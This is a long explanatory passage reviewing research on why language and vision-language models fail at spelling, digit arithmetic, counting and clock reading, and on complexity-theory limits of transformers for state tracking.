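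In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property, such as a word's last letter, from a network's internal numbers. The numbers at a word's own tokens already encoded its last letter, even in a sentence with no question about spelling. Most of that information was in the embeddings, and larger models did not reliably encode more of it.

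Asking a model for a word's last letter added a signal at the position where the model answers, and this signal grew with model size. It was weaker than the information in the word's own tokens in the smallest model, but stronger in a 14-billion-parameter model. Scale therefore seems to improve how well models use spelling more than how well they store it, although a probe can't establish what the network does with the information.

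### When the ability appears

Cosma and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 19 text-editing tasks, 12 of which require knowledge of letters, such as removing every r. The vocabulary consisted of random strings of equal length plus single characters, so the only way to learn a token's spelling was to work it out from the tasks. The ability appeared suddenly and late. They also tested a modified design in which a small added module lets each token attend to its own letters. The table gives the training step at which letter tasks first rose above a very low threshold, for tokens of four characters:

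| Parameters | Standard, 8,192 tokens | With letter module | Standard, 16,384 tokens | With letter module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The smallest standard network would have seemed incapable of the tasks, but the same design learned them at a larger size. Adding the letter module, which has only a million parameters, made learning start earlier by about as much as making the network fifteen times larger.

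Their explanation treats spelling as a web of links between tokens and letters, which becomes useful once enough links are in place. It predicts that the starting point grows with the square root of vocabulary size times token length. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the start by a factor of 1.41, and the factors in the table are 1.44 and 1.36. These networks were trained only on such tasks. On Wikipedia sentences, with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers, the small standard network did not learn the letter tasks at all during training.

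### Letter tasks in 2026

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy at counting the characters in a string rose from 69.8 percent at 2 billion parameters to 88.0 percent at 9 billion and 95.8 percent at 27 billion. Most models with 27 billion parameters or more also scored at least 90 percent at checking whether a string contains a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string.

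Other tasks remain hard. One model scored 89 percent at counting the single-letter edits needed to turn one string into another, but no other model exceeded 43 percent. No model scored above 6.75 percent at copying the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words, a task people would also find tedious. The test leaves out the large commercial models.

Older small models do far worse. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters with close to the 33 percent accuracy expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word.

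The strawberry question has become a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots from November 2025 in which leading models answer the question correctly but get variants wrong, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper suggests that developers may have trained recent models on the question. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

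SyntaxBench also suggests that hidden letters are not the whole problem. Without a chain of thought or solved examples, models counted the characters of English words correctly 97.7 percent of the time when the word was a single token, but only 46.2 percent when it had six or more. If hidden letters were the only difficulty, single-token words should be the hardest. A model can learn the length of a common token as one fact, but for a word split into several tokens it must know each length and add them. One model counted 14 characters instead of 13 in "verisimilarly", which is split as "ver", "isim" and "ilarly".

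Words with more tokens are also longer and rarer, so this comparison mixes several causes. *CharBench* (2025) found that tokenisation plays no significant role in its letter tasks and that other properties correlate more strongly with performance. Acharya and colleagues summarise those properties as word length and the number of characters to count. But Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length, and in 23 of the 25 cases with a significant difference, the models did better on the random strings, which have more tokens per character. Both tokenisation and counting therefore affect performance.

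### Digits in the wrong groups

The tokenisers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. People group them from the right. Singh and Strouse made the models use the human grouping by adding commas. For one addition problem, the two groupings are:

830 208 0 + 352 945 6 = 118 315 36

8 302 080 + 3 529 456 = 11 831 536

In the second line, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same place: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In the first line, the token 315 depends on digits from two different tokens of each number.

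On 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, grouping digits with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Other separators, such as dollar signs, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. Extra tokens that left the digit grouping unchanged did not help.

Without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 percent of the time when the answer had more digits than either number. In nearly all its errors, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit begins the answer's second token, but in the example above it depends on digits at the end of the two numbers' first tokens. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, the two groupings gave similar accuracy.

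The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is smaller, so scale seems to help a network overcome a bad grouping of digits. Developers can also choose a different grouping. Llama 2 and Mistral give each digit its own token, which removes this source of error when adding numbers, though long multiplication remains difficult for reasons that have more to do with training.

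### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.9

The well-known error of judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 also comes from tokens, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). The tokeniser often splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9", and the model then compares 11 with 9. A model's written reasoning can follow the same pattern. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters compares 9.11 with 9.8, writes that 11 is greater than 8, and concludes that 9.11 is larger.

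Tokens can't fully explain the error, because a model can compare the same two numbers correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. It was always wrong when the prompt began with "Q:" and always right in a plainer format. It compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both formats, although that pair invites the same mistake. Copying the attention patterns of one middle layer from the successful format into the failing one corrected the answer. So the trained network could already compare 9.8 with 9.11, but whether it did so depended on the format. The evidence covers one model and essentially one question, since the thousand repetitions used a setting that removes nearly all randomness.

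Multi-digit tokens also don't keep a network from learning digits. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, yet *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that most of the model's addition errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. One would expect such errors if the model represents each digit separately and gets one wrong. The mistake of treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number may also come from the training text, since 9.11 follows 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections. None of these experiments measured how much such text contributes.

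### Three remedies

A model can spell a word out letter by letter in its chain of thought, which gives each letter its own token. If hidden letters were the only problem, this should solve it. In SyntaxBench, a chain of thought raised character-counting accuracy on English words of six or more tokens from 46 to 75 percent, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong. On palindromes, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when it used a chain of thought. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* reports a model that spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly and still counted two r's.

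When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat each addition problem with commas before solving it, the model was almost as accurate as when the problems had commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model could regroup the digits by rewriting the problem, but it did not do so within a forward pass.

Another remedy is to have the model write a short program. A command that counts the r's in a string works on characters and counts correctly every time, so the model only has to copy the word and write the right command. Small models could not always do this. In *StringLLM* (2024), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 22 percent of tasks on random strings when prompted to write programs, and 67 percent after further training on string tasks. The architecture had not changed, so much of the failure was due to training.

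The most direct test of the tokeniser is to remove it. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and each English letter takes one byte. Reading bytes makes the input at least four times longer, which is costly. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, reduced the cost by grouping bytes into patches. A small transformer reads the bytes, a large one runs once per patch, and another small one turns the result back into bytes. A separate small model decides where patches begin by calculating how uncertain the next byte is:

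uncertainty = −(sum over all possible bytes of p × log p)

A new patch starts where uncertainty is high, typically at the beginning of a word. H-Net, described in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns the boundaries together with the rest of the network. According to *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), both designs match tokenised models at equal training computation.

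Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter byte model with a tokenised model trained with the same amount of computation. The byte model scored 61.1 on general tasks against the tokenised model's 60.0, and 54.1 against 27.5 on CUTE. The CUTE gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests. When asked whether a word contains a letter, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would score 50 percent, the tokenised model scored 0.0 percent, so it was probably not answering in the required form. The byte model scored 55.9 percent, barely better than guessing. It spelled nearly perfectly and was far better than the tokenised model at substituting letters (48.7 against 0.4 percent), but was hardly better at deleting them (35.9 against 34.6) or inserting them (7.6 against 7.5).

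Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted a finished tokenised model to bytes, using less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget. They kept its large transformer and replaced the parts around it. The converted model greatly outperformed the original on letter tasks, though its extra training included CUTE-style tasks, so practice may account for some of the gain. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tokeniser but varies how words split into tokens during training, which exposes the network to the smaller pieces.

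### An architectural cause without an architectural limit

Tokenisers hide letters from transformers, but they are a design choice, and transformers can work without them. Even with a tokeniser, hidden letters are not an architectural limit, because a network can store the spelling of every token and larger networks get better at using it. The problem is better described as a lack of scale, which the architecture makes unusually hard to overcome.

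Tokenisation does not explain the errors that remain once the letters are visible. The byte model still fails to insert letters, and a model can miscount r's that it has just written out. Those tasks require counting or tracking positions, where attention has its own limits. Models also fail the neon-sign task, where the letters are in a picture and no text tokeniser is involved.

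## Counting and locating things in pictures

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text and answer in text. The neon sign from the opening example reaches such a model as a grid of pixels, which then goes through several conversions, each of which can lose information.

### From pixels to words

The system usually shrinks the picture, then cuts it into square patches. One common encoder uses pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. If the original photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, each remaining pixel covers an area about 12 pixels across, so faint steam above a mug may vanish.

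A vision encoder, typically a transformer, then turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the other patches. Developers often take this encoder from CLIP, which is trained to make the numbers for a picture more similar to those for its own caption and less similar to those for other captions. The caption "a dog on a lawn" fits a dog facing left or right, so this training does little to make the encoder record the direction.

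Next, a small network converts the encoder's numbers into the format of the language model's token embeddings. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this network as a translation block, which developers usually train with the rest of the system to answer questions about pictures. The conversion can lose details that those questions rarely involve.

The language model receives the converted patches together with the question and produces an answer. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, suspected that errors arise because the encoder processes the image before the question comes in. It can't process the mugs again in more detail when the task is to count them. The language model may also fail to use the information in the patches.

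### Pictures that the encoder confuses

To find out what CLIP loses, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large photo collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, encodes very differently. The paper asked 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Models got credit only for answering correctly for both pictures of a pair, which guessing achieves 25 percent of the time. Only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people.

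The team also sorted the questions into nine kinds and tested CLIP-style encoders with 428 million to 5 billion parameters. They concluded that more scale helped with only two kinds, colour and the state of an object. The smallest encoder matched 20 percent of the counting pairs correctly, and the largest matched 27 percent. Both scored 13 percent on direction.

These scores are coarse, since each kind had only 15 pairs and the entire gain in counting comes from one pair. The newer encoders also did slightly better than the conclusion suggests. Some encoders with just under a billion parameters reached 53 percent on viewpoint, compared with 13 percent for the smallest, although their training data and methods also differed.

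The comparison with DINOv2 suggests that CLIP's training objective is a likelier cause than its architecture. The two encoders used in the search have the same basic design, yet DINOv2 distinguishes pictures that CLIP represents as nearly the same, so the architecture can capture the difference. DINOv2 may well have blind spots of its own that this search could not find. When the researchers gave a language model patch features from both encoders, it answered questions about such pictures better and still followed instructions well.

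### Information that never reaches the answer

Rahmanzadehgervi's group wanted tasks that require almost no knowledge of the world, so they drew lines, circles and squares. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude on seven tasks, one of them with two kinds of shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Chance | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
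| Count the crossings of two lines | 33 | 57 | 75 |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50 | 87 | 94 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6 | 79 | 88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20 | 39 | 66 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20 | 31 | 78 |
| Count nested squares | 25 | 75 | 92 |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5 | 47 | 74 |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33 | 49 | 58 |

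The models averaged 58 percent overall, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78 percent. Changing the size of the picture made little difference, so shrinking it was probably not the main problem. Spacing mattered much more, and some models came close to 100 percent when the shapes or letters were well apart.

In the two small open models that researchers could check, the encoder had kept the relevant detail, even though the mistakes look like blurred vision. The researchers trained simple probes on the encoder's numbers to answer the questions about circles and crossing lines. The probes were right at least 99.47 percent of the time, both before and after the translation block. A probe has an easier job than the full model because it learns only one task, but its success means that neither the encoder nor the translation block had destroyed the answer.

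Fu and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion on a wider range of visual tasks. According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), they found that direct readouts of the visual information did better than the complete vision-language model, and they concluded that the bottleneck was how the language model used that information. A direct readout involves no language. For instance, a program can find the point on one cat that corresponds to another cat's left ear by comparing the encoder's numbers for that ear with its numbers for each point on the first cat and picking the most similar.

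The language model does process the picture. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well objects in a picture could be marked out using the numbers at each layer. This improved gradually over the first two-thirds of the layers, then dropped steeply in the final layers. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the exchange of information between patches in three models, and the language model largely made up for it. These results make it less likely that the language models' architecture prevents them from using the picture.

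One possible reason vision-language models don't use this visual information is that training teaches them to turn pictures into names. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models did substantially better on things with names than on things without, even though probes found enough information in both cases. A model can compare two shapes by their names if one is a star and the other a heart, but there is no word for the exact gap between two circles.

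### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed one detail in pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. They gave 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed rows from game boards. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17 percent overall and 2 percent for the animal legs.

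About 76 percent of the answers to the altered pictures would have been right for the originals. A perfect score on ordinary pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model is counting, since a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without using the legs in the picture.

The encoders had again kept the information, since a probe on their representations answered 95 percent of the leg questions correctly. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised the models' average accuracy across all tasks from 17 to 38 percent.

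In the two model families that Vo and colleagues compared, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, larger models tended to do worse and gave the expected answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36 percent accuracy, and one of them had only 2 billion parameters. This suggests that training matters more than size, though even the counting models got most answers wrong.

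On part of the test, reasoning longer before answering raised accuracy to about 40 percent, but accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer still. The model o4-mini did better the longer it spent cropping and enlarging the picture with its own programs, but it used them on only 30 percent of the questions, so its overall score hardly changed.

People's scores ranged from about 45 to 96 percent under time pressure, so the test is harder for them than it sounds. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, did about as badly as the earlier models. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found a similar weakness with optical illusions. Many models kept their answer after the researchers altered the picture to make the opposite answer correct. These results predate the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how those models would score.

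### Telling the time

To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, tell them apart and judge their angles. In *Lost in Time* (2025), all seven models misread simple clocks showing 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, while only one misread 12:00.

The best-known test of clock reading is ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which uses 180 clock designs. The first question is whether the clock shows a possible time. The often repeated figure that AI reads clocks correctly about half the time comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which gives 50.6 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 (50.1 percent in its summary) and about 90 percent for people. That figure is already out of date, as *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a best score of 66.7 percent in September 2026, up from 13.3 percent when the test appeared a year earlier.

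When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models. Errors that large are more like mixing up the hands than misjudging an angle.

Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further on 5,000 computer-generated clocks. The models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the two hands also got worse at judging their direction. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty comes less from the training data than from how models combine several visual cues. This conclusion seems too strong, because the 5,000 artificial clocks may have been too few and too uniform.

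Other evidence points to training. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered "10:10", the time watches usually show in advertisements, for more than 20 percent of real-world clock pictures, although few clocks in the test showed that time. On ClockBench, one version of the model Qwen3-VL scored 39.4 percent, while a version that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4 percent. Both have 235 billion parameters, so the difference must come mostly from their post-training and the way they answer.

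Neural networks could read clocks well before this. *It's About Time* (2021) presented a system that crops the clock out of a photograph, straightens it and reads the time, even from a poor picture or an odd angle. The system sometimes mixed up the hour and minute hands too.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

Some errors arise only when a picture contains several objects. Suppose a layer has one feature for each colour and one for each shape, and simply adds up the features of everything present. A red square and a blue circle then give

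red + square + blue + circle

and so do a blue square and a red circle. Linking each colour to the right shape is known as the binding problem. A vision transformer has some protection against it, because separate objects mostly occupy separate patches, but later layers have to preserve the link between each feature and its place.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models with tasks psychologists use on people. One task was to detect whether a picture contained a particular object among 4 to 50 others. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 percent of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain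 the errors. In the harder version, only the combination of color and shape distinguishes the target, because other objects share each feature separately.

The models counted accurately up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six onward. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same.

The most direct test varied how many chances the models had to mix up features. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form what Campbell and colleagues call a feature triplet. One pair shares a colour and another shares a shape, so a model could wrongly report a yellow X. The models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects and made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets.

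People make the same kinds of mistakes when they see a scene only briefly. They can't reliably judge the number of objects beyond about four to six, and they sometimes report the colour of one object with the shape of another. Given more time, they avoid these errors by attending to objects one at a time. An encoder that processes all objects together in a fixed number of layers resembles a person who gets only one glance.

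Similar errors don't prove a similar mechanism, but later work examined the models' internal workings. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models learn to bind features using an object's position as an index, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. The architecture can therefore bind features, but the trained models do so unreliably. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes a noticeable drop in accuracy when objects are crowded together or share features.

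Binding errors may be a side effect of a useful design, in which objects share features. With 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 textures, a network needs 30 features if all objects share them, but 1,000 if every combination has its own. Shared features also let the network represent combinations that were not in its training data. Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors are a sign that a model shares features this way. They also found that models did better on visual analogies when the pictures were prepared so that objects interfered less, with no change to the networks.

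### Does size help?

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, automated the search for weaknesses. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to ask questions about photographs that another model would get wrong, then sorted the questions by the skills they require. Some skills stayed hard for all three models they tested, and others improved greatly. The table shows how often the models failed, in percent:

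| Skill | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Recognising logos | 56.6 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Reading text | 55.0 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Spotting small differences | 58.2 | 44.4 | 12.2 |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| Completing an image | 42.9 | 51.7 | 16.7 |

Jain and colleagues suggest that greater capacity alone does not fix the limitations behind the persistent failures. Their three models cover too small a range of sizes to support this, since the largest has less than three times as many parameters as the smallest and all are tiny by current standards. The improvements are also hard to credit to size, because most of them came between the 7 and 8 billion parameter models, which are close in size but belong to different generations. The failure rates are inflated because the questions were meant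 to cause errors, and noisy because the automatic grader agreed with people only 75 percent of the time on which answers were wrong.

Large commercial models have since become good at some of these tasks, though unevenly. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way each symbol on an eye chart pointed, a task similar to the question about the dog. In their fast modes, GPT was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 43 percent. Grok improved from 64 to 97 percent when it reasoned before answering, while GPT got slightly worse. Through its developer interface, Claude scored 98.6 percent with a full prompt and 50.1 percent with a reduced one, so at least some failures on this test don't come from a missing ability.

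Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which tests drawing an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Both scored 0.586, on a scale where 0 is a random plan and 1 is a perfect one. But most of the remaining errors on the elementary tasks that Kelly and colleagues collected are still on visual questions.

### Drawing hands, letters and clocks

In an image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and another network produces a picture from them. Campbell and colleagues tested four generators and found the same pattern as in counting. The pictures usually had the right number of animals or foods for requests of up to about five, but often the wrong number for larger requests. The generators also made more errors when the requested objects shared features.

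Early image generators were notorious for drawing hands with extra or fused fingers. Fingers look alike, overlap and are often partly hidden in photographs, so a network can learn to draw a convincing finger without learning how many belong on a hand. The image classifiers that responded to repeated fox ears had a similar weakness. Newer generators draw hands much better, but their developers changed the model size, training data and design together, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

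Lettering allows a better comparison. In 2022, Google built its image generator Parti in several sizes. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, produced garbled signs, while the largest, with 20 billion, could write a short phrase legibly. Liu and colleagues (2022) changed the text encoder to take characters instead of tokens, and their generators spelled considerably better, especially rare words. Either more scale or a different encoding of the prompt can reduce spelling errors in images, much as both did for letter tasks in text.

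Image generators also favour 10:10 when they draw clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) compared the hands of each drawn clock with the requested time and counted 10:10 errors separately from swapped hands and from times meant for another clock in the same picture. Changing the prompt reduced the bias only a little, but supplying a reference picture overcame it, so the networks can draw other times when a picture specifies them.

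## What one pass through a transformer cannot compute

The Go programs that overlooked surrounded rings and the vision encoders that mixed up crowded objects all have a fixed number of layers. So does a language model, and when it answers straight away, it can use only those layers to work out the answer. Theorems about this restriction come closer than any experiment to establishing an architectural limit.

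### Layers are successive steps

A transformer layer updates every position in the text at the same time, using only what earlier layers have computed. Other positions can therefore use a layer's results only in later layers. A network with 40 layers can pass information between positions at most 40 times in succession, however long the text is. Wider layers let the network do more computation in parallel but don't raise this limit.

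Earlier language models, known as recurrent networks, read one token at a time and updated a running summary, so learning from 10,000 tokens took 10,000 successive steps. Designers built the transformer to process all the tokens of a training text together, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, argue that this parallelism causes the limits of transformers, and they expect similar limits in any other design that developers can train at massive scale.

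### Five shuffled cups

Theorists often study this restriction with a version of the shell game. Five cups stand in a row while somebody swaps two of them, then another two, and so on. The task is to say where each cup ends up. Problems like this, in which a series of events changes a situation step by step, are called state-tracking problems.

A person follows the cups one swap at a time, which takes n successive steps for n swaps. Many helpers working at once could finish sooner by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs. To do this, they write each shuffle as five digits, which give the new places of the cups that started in places 1 to 5. Swapping places 1 and 2 is then 21345. Here is the method for eight swaps:

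| Round | What the helpers have |
|---|---|
| Start | swap 1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 1–4, 2–3 |
| 1 | 31245, 32154, 15432, 43215 |
| 2 | 13254, 45123 |
| 3 | 41532 |

The first entry in round 1 combines the swaps 1–2 and 2–3. The cup in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3, so the entry starts with a 3. The last row shows where each cup ends up. For example, the cup from place 1 ends in place 4, and the cup from place 2 ends in place 1.

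Each round halves the number of entries, so n swaps take about log₂ n rounds. That is 3 rounds for 8 swaps, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. Because the number of rounds keeps growing, a network that works this way runs out of layers once there are enough swaps. It could avoid this only with a shortcut that takes a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are.

Such a shortcut exists for four cups. Any shuffle of four cups breaks down into four running totals that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and attention can add up a whole sequence at once. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a construction that uses eight layers for each total, so roughly 32 layers would be enough for any number of swaps. This assumes an idealised transformer, whose attention averages exactly over the best-matching positions. Shuffles of five cups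 do not break down in this way, which is also why no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to show that no cleverer shortcut exists. A circuit connects simple gates that turn zeros and ones into a zero or a one, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each input length n has its own circuit, and theorists ask how the circuits must grow as n grows.

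TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially in the input length n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Each gate may read any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits have majority gates, which output a one if most of their inputs are ones and so can count in a single step.

NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates read at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n. The pairwise method solves the five-cup problem this way, so the problem is in NC¹. It is also among the hardest problems in NC¹, because a TC⁰ solution to it would give a TC⁰ solution to every other problem in the class.

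Merrill and Sabharwal proved that circuits in TC⁰ can simulate one forward pass of a transformer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) lists the assumptions: the number of layers is constant, the text length is at most polynomial in n, and each number inside the network has at most a constant times log n bits. The simulation works because attention computes a weighted average, and majority gates can do the necessary additions and divisions in constant depth. Since the number of layers is constant, the total depth is too.

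If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. This holds for every setting of the parameters, so no amount of training data would help. Widening the layers would not help either, even if the width grew polynomially with the length of the text.

The limit on precision still allows enough bits to give each position its own number. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16, which makes them weaker in theory. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, ordinary attention with fixed precision can only track values that never change after they are first written, although some ways of rounding allow a little more. With unlimited precision, the theorem would no longer apply, because a single number could encode the entire text.

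### Still unproved in late 2026

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. *TC0 wires*, a page in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open in August 2026. According to the page, known methods prove only that, for one simple function of n inputs, a circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires. For a million inputs and a depth of 4, this bound is roughly 1.5 million wires, or 1.5 per input.

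A modest improvement on this bound would prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The same kind of bound would have to hold for one of the hardest problems in NC¹, with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41. This is hard to prove because TC⁰ circuits can probably generate numbers that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Most known proof techniques would yield such a test, so they can't work here if TC⁰ circuits can do this.

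AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. No title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the company's results as of 7 October, mentions a separation of the two classes. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year but explains that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, also from November, still assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

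### Long inputs and fixed tasks

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, but real tasks have a particular size. Suppose a network needs four layers for each round of the pairwise method. With 40 layers it can do 10 rounds and follow about 1,000 swaps. Doubling the number of layers squares the number of swaps it can follow, so with 80 layers it can follow about a million.

This makes the failure hard to classify as a limit of architecture or a lack of scale. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot do the task beyond some length, which is an architectural limit. But developers usually add layers when they enlarge a network, and for any particular length, a deep enough network can do the task. A failure at 50 swaps would then mean that the network was too small or that training had failed.

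By the same calculation, a large model has more than enough layers to track 20 swaps with the pairwise method, so the theorem can't explain why it loses track. The theorem applies even less to counting four mugs in a picture, because the picture has a fixed size and majority gates can count in constant depth anyway. If a model fails at short tasks like these, the likelier explanation is that training never led it to a method that works.

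### What trained networks can track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tests networks on state tracking, with sequences of up to about 64,000 changes. It sorts the problems into four kinds, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a computer program. The table compares small networks that contain recurrent layers, tested on sequences longer than those in their training, with commercial models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families:

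| Kind of change | Example | Small recurrent networks | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | generalise fully | do well |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | generalise fully | do well |
| Update from own value | x = x + 5 | generalise fully | get much worse with length |
| Exchange | swap x and y | generalise somewhat | near zero on the hardest |

Small transformers did worse than the theoretical limits require. They could not learn the exchange problems even at the lengths they trained on, and they failed on longer sequences of the easiest kind of problem. An ordinary transformer can in principle solve that kind at any length, so limited expressivity can't explain the failure on longer sequences. The cause is probably difficulty in learning the solution.

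Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found the same imbalance in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, which compared the predictions of seven theories, including TC⁰, with the performance of small transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. An "easy" prediction often relies on parameters that a theorist worked out by hand, which training may never find. In other cases, it means only that no theorem rules the task out.

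A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. On parity, which asks whether a sequence has an odd number of ones, Altabaa's transformers could not fit even their training data. This suggests that the obstacle was in training, rather than in the expressivity limits that several of the theories invoke.

### A design that can swap

The recurrent design in these tests, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a table of numbers S and changes it at every token:

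new S = a (I − b k kᵀ) S + b k vᵀ

The network computes the lists k and v and the numbers a and b from the current token. Multiplying S by the table I leaves S unchanged, and k kᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of k. Suppose a is 1, b is 2, v is all zeros, and k has about 0.71 in its first place, about −0.71 in its second and zeros elsewhere. The update then swaps the first two rows of S and leaves the others unchanged, which corresponds to swapping two cups.

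If b is at most 1, a single update can weaken or erase a stored direction but cannot reverse it. With b up to 2, this design can solve every state-tracking problem with a finite number of states, even at fixed precision. However, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that some state-space models, a family of recurrent alternatives to transformers, have limits similar to those of transformers.

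Such theorems can depend on small technical details. An earlier proof, which assumed exact multiplication, showed that recurrent networks with b at most 1 cannot tell sequences of odd and even length apart. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a network with b at most 1 that exploits rounding to tell them apart.

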